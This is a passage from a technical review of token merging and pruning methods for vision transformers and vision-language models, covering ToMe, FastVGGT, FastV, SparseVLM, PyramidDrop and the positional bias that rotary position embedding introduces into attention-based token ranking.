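| ViT-L, 384 pixels | 23 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 2.0× |
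| ViT-L, 224 pixels | 8 | 85.8 | 83.6 | 2.0× |
| ViT-B, 224 pixels | 16 | 84.6 | 80.4 | 2.0× |

ViT-H ("Huge") is larger than ViT-L, and ViT-B ("Base") is smaller. The top two models also had the most pre-training, on 3.6 billion images. Bolya and colleagues attribute large models' tolerance of merging to their depth, because more layers allow more gradual merging. Resolution seems to matter too. At the same depth and nearly the same speed-up, ViT-L lost 2.3 points on images 224 pixels wide and 0.8 points at 384. Each patch covers less of the scene in a larger image, so neighbouring patches should be more alike.

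Training with merging reduces the accuracy lost to merging, especially in small models. For masked autoencoders fine-tuned on 224-pixel images, it cut the loss from 4.9 points to 1.7 in ViT-B and from 1.7 to 0.6 in ViT-L, at about twice the original speed. On Kinetics-400, a set of short video clips, merging made a ViT-L trained without it 2.2 times as fast and lowered its accuracy from 84.7% to 84.5%. In these clips, ToMe sometimes merged a moving ball into one token across several frames.

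Tests on one ViT-L, which scored 86.0% with all its tokens, partly explain why merging works better than deletion. With 98% of the tokens removed by the last layer, random deletion scored 79.2% and deletion by attention scored 79.5%. Matching similar tokens as ToMe does, but keeping only one from each match, scored 81.0%, while averaging the matched tokens scored 84.3%. Knowing which tokens have a near-duplicate thus adds a point or two. Averaging adds about three more, so even a token with a close match elsewhere in the image holds some information of its own.

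Putting the first half of the sequence in set A and the second half in set B reduced accuracy from 84.3% to 81.1%. Patches are in reading order, so this split matches the top half of a picture with the bottom half and keeps most neighbours from merging. The drop is consistent with the finding from masked pre-training that much of an image's redundancy is between adjacent patches.

Merging's advantage over deletion disappears at lower compression. When Liang and colleagues deleted tokens from an already trained DeiT-S, reducing its operations from 4.6 billion to about 3.0 billion, it lost 1.3 points. A ViT-S of the same size, not trained for merging, lost 1.4 points when ToMe made about the same saving. At 2.3 billion operations, the losses were 6.0 points with deletion and 4.4 with merging. The two networks were trained differently, so small differences mean little.

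Merging and deletion also perform similarly when the model is trained with them. DeiT-S trained with ToMe scored 79.4%, while DynamicViT, which deletes tokens, scored 79.3% with slightly more computation. Bolya and colleagues point out that an off-the-shelf ViT-S with merging matches these scores without this training, but that model scored 81.4% before merging, so it lost about two points.

ToMe is no longer the best choice for heavy compression. *Prune-and-Merge* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which ToMe was most effective when at least half the tokens were kept. *Why Training-Free Token Reduction Collapses* (Yang, 2026) tested ToMe and three later methods on ViT-L, and all four lost 23 to 40 points when r rose from 9 to 11.

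Arithmetic probably explains part of this. A 224-pixel image has 196 patches, and merging 9 in each of 24 layers would mean removing 216, more than the image has. The same arithmetic could explain why Yang found, across seven models, that the breaking point was inversely proportional to the number of layers. But the choice of tokens matters too. With 63% of the computation removed, Yang's own method, CATIS, scored 81.0%, while the other four scored between 43% and 65%. CATIS rates each token separately instead of comparing pairs, then protects, merges or deletes tokens based on those ratings.

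### Where merging goes wrong

ToMe starts merging in the first layer, which may be too early. Heo, Azizi and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Acceleration of ViTs with Delayed Spatial Merging*, found that the average similarity between tokens in DeiT-S falls over the first few layers and then rises through the rest of the network. They argue that merging tokens while similarity is still falling is counterproductive. Their method merges nothing in the first layers, then merges only within small windows of the image, and finally merges tokens from anywhere in the image. It cut the computation of ViT-S and ViT-B by more than 40% while losing less than one point of accuracy, and at best it beat ToMe by more than a point. The gain on ViT-L was negligible.

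Whether to delay merging depends on how much computation one wants to save. Bolya and colleagues tried 15,000 random schedules for spreading the merges across layers. For small savings, the best schedules merged more tokens late, as Heo and colleagues would predict. For large savings, the best schedules merged more tokens early, presumably because an early merge reduces the computation in every later layer.

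In deep layers, tokens become so alike that the choice of which to merge is close to arbitrary. Yang ranked all pairs of tokens by similarity, once for a clean image and once for the same image with heavy noise. In DeiT-3 Base, a 12-layer model, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.88 in the early layers but only 0.27 in the deep ones. This is a harsh test, though, and a ranking that changes under noise may still be good on clean images.

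ToMe also ignores where patches are in the image, except for what the position vectors contribute. In photographs with two dogs or several beetles, it merges the same body part from all of the animals into one token. This does no harm when the task is to name the animal, but it could easily cause errors when the task is to count them.

Huang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *ToSA*, blame the early layers, where tokens mostly represent edges and textures, so that patches from different objects can look alike. They give each patch a second vector that encodes its row, its column and its estimated distance from the camera. In layer i of L, the similarity used for matching is

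$$S = \frac{i}{L}\,S_{\text{visual}} + \left(1 - \frac{i}{L}\right) S_{\text{spatial}}$$

so position dominates at first and appearance later. They applied this to the image encoder of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a vision-language model, without retraining:

| Test | All tokens | ToMe, half kept | ToSA, half kept | ToMe, 10% kept | ToSA, 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting questions | 77.1 | 53.1 | 64.1 | 54.1 | 59.9 |
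| GQA, general questions about images | 66.0 | 62.7 | 63.2 | 57.4 | 57.8 |

With half as many tokens, ToMe lost 24 points on counting and about 3 on general questions. ToSA, which adds position information, recovered nearly half of the counting loss but made little difference on GQA. It still scored 13 points below the full model on counting. Using appearance first and position later gave worse counting results than ToSA's order, which supports the diagnosis about early layers.

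Segmentation, which assigns a category to every pixel, is harder still because a merged token has only one vector, but the program must produce an output for each of its original patches. The usual solution is unmerging, in which the program records which patches went into each token and copies the token's final vector back to all of them. If a token combines patches from both sides of an object's edge, they all get the same vector and the edge can disappear.

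Newer methods for segmentation therefore restrict which tokens may merge. In *Decoder-Agnostic Token Merging for Vision Transformers*, Bercy, Poreba and colleagues (2026) compare each patch only with its immediate neighbours and merge connected groups whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Pictures with large uniform areas thus lose more tokens than cluttered ones, whereas ToMe uses a fixed r. They merge only once, after the first or second layer, and train the network with merging in place. On ADE20K, a standard segmentation dataset, this removed 22–47% of the computation. Accuracy fell more for segmentation than for image classification. *SCMerge* (2026) also takes position into account but needs no training. *MPM* (2026) introduces another training-free method and names faithful reconstruction for the output stage as one of the main challenges for merging in general.

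### Merging where geometry has to be exact

In 2025 merging succeeded on three-dimensional reconstruction, a task that seems poorly suited to it. VGGT, a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, estimates the camera positions, the depth of every pixel and a three-dimensional model from a set of photographs of a scene. Each photograph becomes 1,041 tokens, so 1,000 photographs make over a million. The network alternates between frame attention, within one photograph, and global attention, across all of them. Global attention takes most of the running time when there are many photographs.

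Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FastVGGT*, noticed that different tokens produce very similar patterns of global attention, which suggested that much of the computation was redundant. But ordinary merging failed, raising the error from 0.21 to between 0.32 and 0.77, depending on how they split the tokens. They measured error by the Chamfer distance, which is based on the distance from each reconstructed point to the nearest true point and vice versa.

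Their method, FastVGGT, adds three restrictions. VGGT expresses all positions relative to the first photograph, so the tokens of that photograph can absorb others but never disappear into them. About 10% of the tokens in each photograph take no part in merging, so that the network can still match points between views. In the remaining photographs, the program picks the tokens that absorb others evenly across the image. After each round of global attention it unmerges the tokens, and frame attention then processes the full set. With 500 photographs per scene, the restrictions had these effects:

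| Method | Chamfer distance | Error in camera path |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of absorbing tokens | 0.947 | 0.842 |
| Even choice across each photograph | 0.637 | 0.722 |
| Also protecting the first photograph | 0.431 | 0.149 |
| Also keeping 10% of tokens out of merging | 0.411 | 0.141 |

Unmodified VGGT had a distance of 0.420 in this setting. Protecting the first photograph from merging reduced the error in the camera path by almost 80%. Random merging had failed mainly because it damaged this photograph, which is the reference for all the other measurements. To choose the 10% of tokens kept out of merging, Shen and colleagues at first picked the most distinctive ones by the length of their vectors, but picking tokens at regular intervals was about as accurate and took much less computation.

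FastVGGT merges 90% of the tokens from the first layer on, without retraining. For 1,000 photographs, this cut the time from 725 to 181 seconds and also lowered the Chamfer distance from 0.471 to 0.425. For 100 photographs, the distance barely changed, from 0.423 to 0.426. VGGT's errors accumulate as photographs are added, which may explain the improvement on long sequences better than redundancy does. Because merging affects only global attention, the experiment shows that comparisons between photographs can use far fewer tokens, but not that VGGT could drop 90% of its tokens entirely.

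*GPA-VGGT* (2026) warns that this style of merging can lose fine detail where precise geometry matters. It also notes that the approach FastVGGT builds on leaves out ToMe's correction for size, so a token that represents ten patches counts the same as a token that represents one. *LiteVGGT* (2025) uses the geometry of the scene to decide what to merge, and *RegimeVGGT* (2026) distinguishes tokens on the boundaries of objects from those on smooth surfaces. *TurboVGGT* (2026) reports that its own model took 9.6 seconds in tests on indoor scenes, while a fine-tuned FastVGGT of similar accuracy took 14.2 seconds. Raising FastVGGT's merging rate from 90% to 94% saved only a tenth of a second, because selecting, merging and restoring tokens also takes time.

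## FastV: pruning image tokens by the attention they receive

Merging inside an image encoder combines patches by similarity, regardless of the question being asked about the image. The language model also receives the question, so its attention scores may indicate which visual tokens the text draws on. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*, used these scores to decide which tokens to delete. Their method, FastV, needs no retraining, and researchers regularly compare later pruning methods with it. They developed it after measuring how little attention visual tokens receive, though that result is harder to interpret than it seems.

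### Attention per token and attention in total

Chen and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5-7B 1,000 pairs of image and text from four datasets, which covered captions, general-knowledge questions, college-level problems and decisions for robots and vehicles. For each token i of the model's answer and each layer j, they added up the attention scores over four parts of the sequence: the system prompt (a standard text that opens every conversation), the image, the user's instruction and the answer so far. The four sums add up to one. For a part s with |s| tokens and an answer of n tokens, they defined two quantities:

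$$\lambda_s^j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_s^{i,j} \qquad\qquad \epsilon_s^j = \frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_s^{i,j}$$

The attention allocation λ is the total attention that a part receives in layer j, and the attention efficiency ε is the average per token in that part. Both are averaged over heads and the 1,000 pairs.

Attention was spread fairly evenly in the first two layers. In the other 30, the system prompt received 85% of the attention, and an average system-prompt token received 472 times as much as an average visual token, although visual tokens made up 64% of the input.

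The factor of 472 compares attention per token, so a part of the input with many tokens can score low on that measure and still receive a lot of attention in total. In the first two layers, a visual token received about half as much attention as a system-prompt token when the model wrote captions. If the system prompt has 35 tokens, roughly its length in LLaVA-1.5, then the 576 visual tokens together received about eight times as much attention as the whole system prompt. In the deeper layers, assuming the same prompt length, the reported figures imply that all the visual tokens together received only about 3% of the attention.

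The image's 3% share of attention may understate its role. The system prompt contains the first tokens of the sequence, which tend to be attention sinks, and the attention they receive reduces the share left for other tokens. But a layer's output depends on the values as well as the weights, and *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the value vectors of sinks are close to zero. Such a token adds almost nothing to the output, even with a weight of 0.85. If all of the system prompt's 85% went to tokens of this kind, the image would receive a fifth of the remaining attention.

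Newer models have the same imbalance. In seven models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL and Pixtral families, Zhang and colleagues found that one text token received 40% to 65% of the attention from the question. *MINT* (2025) also reports that the system prompt receives the most attention while carrying no useful meaning. The factor of 472 therefore largely measures how strong the sinks are, and is a poor guide to how much the model uses the image.

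### The algorithm

FastV has two settings, the pruning layer K and the pruning ratio R:

1. Run the full sequence through the first K layers.
2. Score each visual token by the attention it receives at layer K.
3. Delete the R% of visual tokens with the lowest scores.
4. Run the shorter sequence through the remaining layers.

The remaining tokens keep their original position information, so the model can still tell which part of the picture each one came from.

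Descriptions of step 2 differ. Chen and colleagues write that they average the attention a token receives from all other tokens. Endo, Wang and Yeung-Levy (2024), in *Feather the Throttle*, say that in practice the score is the attention from the last text token only, and Wen and colleagues describe FastV in the same way. Most of the tokens that can attend to a given patch are usually other patches, which have no access to the question, so an average over all tokens mostly reflects how patches attend to one another. The last text token can attend to the whole question, so its scores can depend on what the user asked. Using only this token also takes less computation, because it needs just one row of the attention matrix, and fast implementations of attention never store the full matrix.

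FastV's ranking assumes that attention indicates importance, but some visual tokens are attention sinks. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found patches in LLaVA-1.5-7B that receive a lot of attention whichever word the model is processing. The same two entries are extremely large in the vectors of these tokens and in the vector of the token that marks the start of the text. Removing these patches barely affected the answers, yet a ranking by attention would put them near the top. FastV probably keeps few such tokens, since Zhang and colleagues counted only about four per image in Qwen3-VL-8B, although these took 66% of the attention given to the image. A larger flaw is positional bias, which makes FastV favour patches near the bottom of the image when it prunes in early layers.

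### What pruning saves

For one layer with n tokens, vectors of length d and a feed-forward network of inner width m, Chen and colleagues estimate the number of operations as

$$C(n) = 4nd^2 + 2n^2d + 2ndm$$

The first term covers the computation of queries, keys, values and the attention output. The second covers the comparison of every token with every other, and the third the feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In a model with T layers, pruning from n to n̂ = (1 − R)n tokens after layer K leaves this fraction of the cost:

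$$\frac{K\,C(n) + (T-K)\,C(\hat n)}{T\,C(n)}$$

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers, with d = 4,096 and m = 11,008. For 576 tokens the quadratic term is only about 3% of the total, so halving the tokens roughly halves the cost of a layer. With K = 2 and R = 50%, the first two layers run at full cost and the other 30 at half:

$$\frac{2 + 30 \times \tfrac{1}{2}}{32} = \frac{17}{32} \approx 53\%$$

Including the quadratic term lowers this to 52%, but Chen and colleagues report 55%. Their figures fit the formula if we add 36 text tokens, which FastV never deletes, to the 576 visual tokens.

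FastV reduces running time by a smaller percentage than it reduces operations. *SparseVLM* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) reports that FastV with 192 visual tokens reduced the operations of LLaVA-1.5-7B by 54% and its running time by 40%, from 57.8 to 34.9 milliseconds.

### Results by layer and ratio

Chen and colleagues tested FastV on two captioning datasets and two sets of questions. Captions for the first two, Nocaps and Flickr30k, are scored by how closely they match human ones. A-OKVQA contains multiple-choice questions that need general knowledge, and MMMU contains college-level questions.

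| Model | K | R | Cost | Nocaps | Flickr30k | A-OKVQA | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | – | 0% | 100% | 99.8 | 67.9 | 76.7 | 34.8 |
| | 2 | 50% | 55% | 99.7 | 67.5 | 77.0 | 34.4 |
| | 2 | 75% | 33% | 94.6 | 63.6 | 75.5 | 34.8 |
| | 2 | 90% | 20% | 72.1 | 43.7 | 70.1 | 35.0 |
| | 3 | 90% | 23% | 87.2 | 55.8 | 71.9 | 34.8 |
| | 5 | 90% | 28% | 88.6 | 59.3 | 70.6 | 33.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | – | 0% | 100% | 102.8 | 73.0 | 82.0 | 36.4 |
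| | 2 | 50% | 55% | 103.1 | 73.4 | 81.0 | 36.7 |
| | 2 | 75% | 32% | 100.5 | 72.5 | 80.9 | 38.1 |
| | 2 | 90% | 19% | 87.9 | 62.0 | 75.0 | 36.3 |

Deleting half the visual tokens after layer 2 barely lowered scores on any of the four benchmarks. When 90% were deleted, the smaller model's captions got much worse and its A-OKVQA score fell by 6.6 points, but its MMMU score did not fall. A caption has to mention whatever is in the picture, while a multiple-choice question may depend on one object or none. The MMMU scores hardly change in any row, so they are weak evidence that the deleted tokens were redundant.

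At R = 90%, pruning one layer later, at K = 3 instead of K = 2, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's Nocaps score from 72.1 to 87.2, while waiting two more layers added only 1.4 points. The text tokens may absorb a lot of visual information in layer 3, or attention in that layer may rank the image tokens better. This experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because K determines both when tokens are removed and which layer's scores rank them.

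The larger model's caption scores fell less at every pruning ratio. With three quarters of its visual tokens deleted, it scored 80.9 on A-OKVQA, four points above the unpruned smaller model, and needed about 63% of that model's computation. The paper's operation counts, 50.2 billion against 99.3 billion, would put that share at about 51%, but they match the formula for a single layer, and the larger model has 40 layers to the smaller one's 32. At R = 50%, the larger model needs slightly more total computation than the unpruned smaller one.

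InstructBLIP, which condenses the image into a small number of tokens before the language model, tolerated pruning less well. On AI2D, a test with scientific diagrams, FastV at K = 2 and R = 50% lowered its score from 45.5 to 43.1, while LLaVA-1.5-13B lost only half a point. When pruning took place after layer 5 instead, InstructBLIP scored 44.4. Chen and colleagues suggest that the earlier condensation had already discarded information. InstructBLIP's larger loss would be expected if FastV mainly removes duplication that the patch grid leaves in place.

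Chen and colleagues tested FastV on video with Video-LLaVA, which represents a clip as 2,048 visual tokens. They asked it 1,000 questions from each of three datasets and used ChatGPT to grade the answers. With half the visual tokens deleted after layer 2, accuracy rose from 18% to 21% on TGIF (short animated clips) and from 70% to 71% on MSVD, but fell from 56% to 55% on MSRVTT. They attribute the gains to the greater redundancy of video. Differences of this size on 1,000 questions could easily be chance, but the results show that half the tokens can be deleted with little loss of accuracy.

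Much heavier pruning does hurt on video. When Zhang, Fan and colleagues reduced Video-LLaVA's 2,048 tokens to 194 with FastV, its average accuracy on four datasets fell from 47.9% to 40.5%, and on TGIF from 18.9% to 10.2%. They also tested FastV on images with LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Visual tokens kept | Average of eight tests, relative to full model | POPE (is an object present?) | ScienceQA (school science) |
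|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 100% | 85.9 | 69.5 |
| 192 | 87.9% | 64.8 | 69.1 |
| 128 | 82.4% | 53.4 | 68.6 |
| 64 | 72.0% | 38.2 | 68.7 |

The same pruning can thus look harmless or very damaging, depending on the test. The measured loss also depends on the implementation and the model. *Evading Visual Aphasia* (2026) reports that FastV lost 0.8% on average over seven tests with about a third of the tokens kept, compared with 12.1% in this table.

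### Ranked and random deletion

Chen and colleagues also pruned tokens at random instead of by attention ranking, still at K = 2 and R = 50%. They used a LLaVA-1.5-7B that they had retrained for comparison with a second model, which was trained from the start with neighbouring visual tokens pooled to halve their number.

| Version | Nocaps | Flickr30k | A-OKVQA | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 100.3 | 70.2 | 78.5 | 34.5 |
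| Half deleted by attention | 100.1 | 70.0 | 78.4 | 34.6 |
| Half deleted at random | 99.5 | 68.3 | 78.2 | 34.2 |
| Trained with half as many tokens | 98.5 | 68.5 | 76.8 | 33.5 |

Deleting tokens at random did almost as well as deleting them by attention ranking, which added more than a point only on Flickr30k. FastV's success at this ratio therefore comes mostly from redundancy in the images rather than from the ranking, since nearly any half of the visual tokens will do. A random half leaves most deleted patches next to a surviving one, and neighbouring patches tend to be alike.

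A better test of the ranking would be the same comparison at 75% or 90%, where the choice of tokens could matter more. Chen and colleagues do not report that comparison for pruning after layer 2. *Evading Visual Aphasia* concludes that FastV's early scores are useful but underestimate 50 to 90 important tokens per image. According to *FP-Prune* (2026), keeping only the most-attended tokens can also miss complementary parts of the scene. For example, ten patches of the same face might all rank highly while the only patch of a distant sign does not.

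Random deletion also matched or beat the model trained on pooled tokens, except on Flickr30k, where it scored 0.2 points lower. Both models process half the tokens in most layers, but the randomly pruned model was trained on all the tokens and still processes all of them in its first two layers. We can't tell from this comparison whether the training or the two full layers helped.

### The anchor-token hypothesis

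Chen and colleagues propose that visual tokens lose attention after layer 2 because the early layers have already collected the relevant visual information in a few "anchor" tokens, which are not visual tokens themselves. Later layers would then get this information from the anchors and make little use of the visual tokens. Their evidence is a set of attention maps in which a few positions receive high attention throughout the answer, from the middle layers on.

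Most of these positions are in the system prompt, which is a serious problem for the hypothesis. LLaVA places the system prompt before the image, so under causal attention its vectors are the same for every image and cannot contain information about the one shown. Anchors that hold visual information would have to come after the image, in the user's instruction or the answer, so the 85% of attention that goes to the system prompt is not evidence that they exist.

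Attention sinks explain the maps without assuming any transfer of information. They may also explain why attention to the image drops so early. According to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), certain visual tokens start to behave as sinks only after layer 2, although they are already nearly identical across images when they enter the language model. The drop at this depth could simply mark where sinks form.

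Deleting 90% of the visual tokens at layer 2 reduced the smaller model's Nocaps score from 99.8 to 72.1, so the anchors could not have collected all the visual information the model needed by that point. It remains plausible that the question and answer tokens gather visual information gradually over many layers. Testing this would require tracing what those tokens contain, which cannot be done by measuring attention.

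### SparseVLM and PyramidDrop

Two methods from later in 2024 kept FastV's basic idea but changed what scores the tokens, how many they delete at each layer, and what happens to the deleted tokens.

SparseVLM scores visual tokens using only some words of the question. In "What is written on the top of the yellow sticker on the fridge?", words like "sticker" and "fridge" refer to the picture, while "is" and "the" do not. Before the language model starts, SparseVLM compares each text token with all the visual tokens and selects those with above-average similarity as "raters". At each layer, it ranks the visual tokens by the attention they receive from the raters. With 64 visual tokens left, scoring by all tokens gave 66.1 on POPE, scoring by all text tokens 74.8, and scoring by the raters 77.5. Most of the gain came from excluding the attention that visual tokens receive from each other. On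 TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, the three results were within a point of each other.

The number of tokens that SparseVLM deletes varies by layer:

$$N = \lambda \,\big(L_v - \mathrm{rank}(P)\big)$$

where $L_v$ is the number of visual tokens, P the matrix of attention scores from text to image, and λ a scaling factor. The rank counts how many rows of the matrix are independent of one another, and Zhang, Fan and colleagues treat a low rank as a sign of redundancy. However, the rank of P cannot exceed the number of text tokens. For a question of 20 tokens and an image of 576, the difference is at least 556 whatever the picture contains, so the length of the question and the choice of λ probably matter more than the image does.

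Finally, SparseVLM recycles the highest-ranked of the tokens it deletes. It groups similar ones and sums each group into one new token, much as merging does. Recycling raised the POPE score from 72.8 to 77.5 with 64 tokens left but only from 85.2 to 85.3 with 192, which suggests that the deleted tokens begin to matter when few others remain. Across eight tests, the full method kept an average of 99.1% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's performance with 192 tokens and 89.3% with 64.

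*PyramidDrop* (Xing, Huang and colleagues, 2024) deletes tokens more gradually than FastV. Xing, Huang and colleagues first removed different shares of LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens at several depths. Accuracy on TextVQA was sensitive to deletion at layer 2, but at layer 16 the model could lose 90% of its visual tokens without an obvious decline. They therefore divided the 32 layers into four stages of eight and deleted half of the remaining visual tokens after each of the first three, leaving 288, 144 and then 72 of the original 576. They ranked the visual tokens using the last token of the instruction. The model processes an average of 270 visual tokens per layer, compared with 306 for FastV at K = 2 and R = 50%.

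Keeping every token for eight layers instead of two brought only a modest gain. Over seven tests, LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 67.5 with all its tokens, 67.1 with PyramidDrop and 66.4 with FastV, which also used slightly more computation. Using PyramidDrop during training cut the time for LLaVA-NeXT-7B from 366 to 218 GPU hours, while the average over eight general tests changed only from 67.6 to 67.5. On DocVQA, which needs fine detail, the score fell from 70.0 to 69.0. A LLaVA-1.5 trained with PyramidDrop also tolerated token deletion better than the ordinary version, so how many tokens a model can lose depends partly on how it was trained.

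Published comparisons disagree on whether PyramidDrop or SparseVLM is better. At 64 tokens, Xing and colleagues report that PyramidDrop kept 87.6% of the full model's performance and SparseVLM 85.9%. Zhang, Fan and colleagues report 73.4% for PyramidDrop and 89.3% for SparseVLM, their own method. The averages cover different tests, but the papers also disagree on individual tests. PyramidDrop's score on MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test, is 58.8 in one paper and 33.3 in the other.

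Comparisons with FastV at equal token counts also need care because Xing and colleagues average the number of visual tokens over all layers. FastV at K = 2 keeps all 576 tokens through the first two layers, so to average 64 it can keep only about 30 tokens in each of the remaining 30 layers. Its poor results under heavy pruning may therefore come partly from deleting nearly all the tokens at once, at a depth where the model still depends on the image, and only partly from choosing the wrong tokens.

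## Positional bias in the attention used to rank image tokens

FastV keeps the visual tokens that receive the most attention from the last text token. In early layers, this attention depends heavily on a token's position in the sequence, so patches near the bottom of the image tend to score higher whatever they contain. Several methods remove most of this bias and recover part of the performance FastV loses. Researchers disagree about whether the bias comes from how language models encode position or from patterns learned from text.

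### Reading order and rotary position embedding

LLaVA-1.5 passes its 576 visual tokens to the language model row by row, from the top left of the image to the bottom right, followed by the question. If 20 text tokens come after the image, the last of them is 20 positions from the bottom-right patch and 595 from the top-left one. These distances come only from flattening a two-dimensional image into a sequence.

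Most current language models encode position with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *RoFormer*. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats every pair as an arrow in a plane. Before the layer compares a query with a key, it turns each arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Because the arrows of both tokens turn, the angle between them depends on position only through the distance r between the tokens. The score before the softmax is

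$$s(r) = \sum_{m=1}^{d/2} |q_m|\,|k_m|\,\cos(\varphi_m + r\,g_m), \qquad g_m = 10{,}000^{-2(m-1)/d}$$

where d is the length of the query, $|q_m|$ and $|k_m|$ are the lengths of the two arrows in pair m, and $\varphi_m$ is the angle between them before turning. The fastest pair turns by 1 radian per position and the slowest by about 1/10,000.

Suppose that a query and a key match perfectly at first, so every $\varphi_m$ is zero. A pair that turns 0.005 radians per position has a cosine of 0.995 at a distance of 20 and −0.99 at 595. It raises the score of the bottom right patch and lowers that of the top left one, even if the two patches are identical. Su, Lu and colleagues presented this decay with distance as an advantage, and it often is in text, because nearby words tend to matter more.

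RoPE does not guarantee the decay, however. *CoCA* (2023) reproduces the mathematical result behind it, which is an upper bound on the score, and the score need not fall when the bound does. If two arrows start out pointing in opposite directions, turning them brings them closer together, and the score rises with distance. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for random queries and keys, the expected score is zero at every distance. It also proves that, for any query and any chosen distance, some key makes attention highest at that distance.

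Their measurements on Gemma 7B, a text model from Google, show that it relies mostly on the slowest pairs. The slowest pair rotates by less than four degrees over 576 positions, so it can compare the content of two tokens almost regardless of where they are. Whether attention falls with distance therefore depends on the queries and keys a model has learned.

### How strong the bias is

Endo and colleagues measured where FastV's retained tokens lie in the image, using a model that combines Llama 2 7B with the SigLIP image encoder. When they deleted 75% of the visual tokens after layer 3, the retained ones were on average 80.7% of the way down the image. An even spread would give 50%, and keeping only the bottom quarter would give 87.5%. The bias was weaker when they pruned after layers 8, 16 and 24, and the retained tokens increasingly covered the object in question.

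Wen and colleagues found the same preference for late tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B over 8,910 samples from POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present. *ASAP* (Pathak and Han, 2026) gives an example where the question is how many cars are in a parking lot. FastV keeps the patches lowest in the image and loses the third car, which is higher up because it is further away.

In *Beyond Text-Visual Attention*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether the bottom of a photograph is more informative. They divided LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens into quarters by position and kept only one quarter at a time. When they pruned in early layers, the last quarter received the most attention, but the two middle quarters gave the best average scores on four tests. The attention bias was already present in the first layer. Both the bias and the advantage of the central tokens weakened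 after about the tenth layer.

A modest positional bias in attention produces a large bias in selection, because FastV keeps only the tokens with the highest scores and a small advantage often decides whether a token is kept. In *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) fitted one exponential curve to the average attention at each position and another to how often FastV kept the token there. On VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs, the fitted attention rises about 2.5-fold from the first visual token to the last, while the fitted frequency of selection rises about 13-fold.

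SparseVLM and PyramidDrop also rank by attention and have the same bias. SparseVLM scores tokens using only the words that refer to the picture, so this restriction does not remove the bias. Scoring by the attention that visual tokens give one another would probably make it worse. *LearnPruner* (2026) reports that this attention rises much more steeply along the sequence than attention from text does.

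### Scoring without RoPE

Endo and colleagues removed the distance term from the ranking by computing the last text token's attention with the plain product of query and key. This is equivalent to setting r to zero for every patch in the formula above. The model's layers still use RoPE, so the retained tokens keep their positions.

They tested this on four grounding datasets, where the model has to give the coordinates of a box around a described object, and on the reading test TextVQA. They compared it with a regular grid of every second patch in each direction, and with a combination of attention and a sparser grid of every third patch:

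| How the retained tokens are chosen | Grounding, K = 3 | Grounding, K = 8 | TextVQA, K = 3 | TextVQA, K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention with RoPE (FastV) | 5.9 | 23.3 | 31.8 | 45.0 |
| Attention without RoPE | 16.7 | 27.3 | 41.6 | 49.0 |
| Regular grid | 28.0 | 30.3 | 41.4 | 42.2 |
| Attention without RoPE plus sparser grid | 27.2 | 35.6 | 46.6 | 51.7 |
| No pruning | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.9 | 54.9 |

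Removing RoPE to correct the bias nearly tripled the grounding score at layer 3, but the grid, which uses neither the question nor the image, scored much higher still. At layer 8, combining attention with the grid beat either alone, though the combination kept somewhat more tokens. With a second image encoder, removing RoPE raised the grounding score at layer 3 from 27.2 to 37.2, and the grid scored 38.3.

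FastV's experiments could not separate the effect of pruning later from that of ranking tokens by a later layer's attention. To test the ranking alone, Endo and colleagues gave the language model only the selected tokens from the start. On RefCOCO, a grounding dataset, the model scored 16.3 with tokens selected at layer 3 without RoPE and 29.8 with tokens selected at layer 8, so later attention does choose better tokens.

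The full method, FEATHER, uses the combined criterion after layer 8 and prunes again after layer 16 using attention without RoPE. It keeps only 3.3% of the visual tokens in the second half of the network. Its grounding score was 39.3, compared with 5.9 for FastV with a similar reduction in computation. Much of that gain comes from pruning later, since FastV's criterion scores 23.3 when applied at layer 8.

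Other studies of position-free scoring found mixed results. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues gave all visual tokens the same position when computing the scores, which improved pruning on all four of their tests. Zhao and colleagues repeated Endo and colleagues' version, which removes RoPE, with FastV on LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the average over ten tests fell from 59.6 to 58.4. Results improved on some tests, including POPE and TextVQA, and worsened on others. The two versions differ slightly, because a shared position still leaves a distance between the image and the question, while removing RoPE leaves none. A model learns its queries and keys with RoPE applied, so scores computed without it may rank some patches in ways the model never uses.

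These scores have another problem besides positional bias. In the image encoder, the top 20% of patches receive about 80% of the class token's attention. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found that the last text token's attention in the language model is spread much more evenly, with or without position information. Small differences therefore decide which patches are kept, and on POPE the corrected ranking was still worse than random selection.

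### Windows, fitted curves and average maps

Wen and colleagues left the scores alone and changed the selection. Their variant, Window FastV, arranges the scores in the two-dimensional layout of the picture, divides the picture into windows $W_{ij}$ and keeps the k highest-scoring tokens in each:

$$\mathcal{I} = \bigcup_{i,j} \operatorname{top}_k \{\alpha_t : t \in W_{ij}\}$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the attention that token t receives. Patches then compete only with others in the same part of the picture. On eight tests with LLaVA-1.5-7B, this raised average performance from 89.8% to 93.2% of the full model's with 144 tokens, and from 78.2% to 87.2% with 64.

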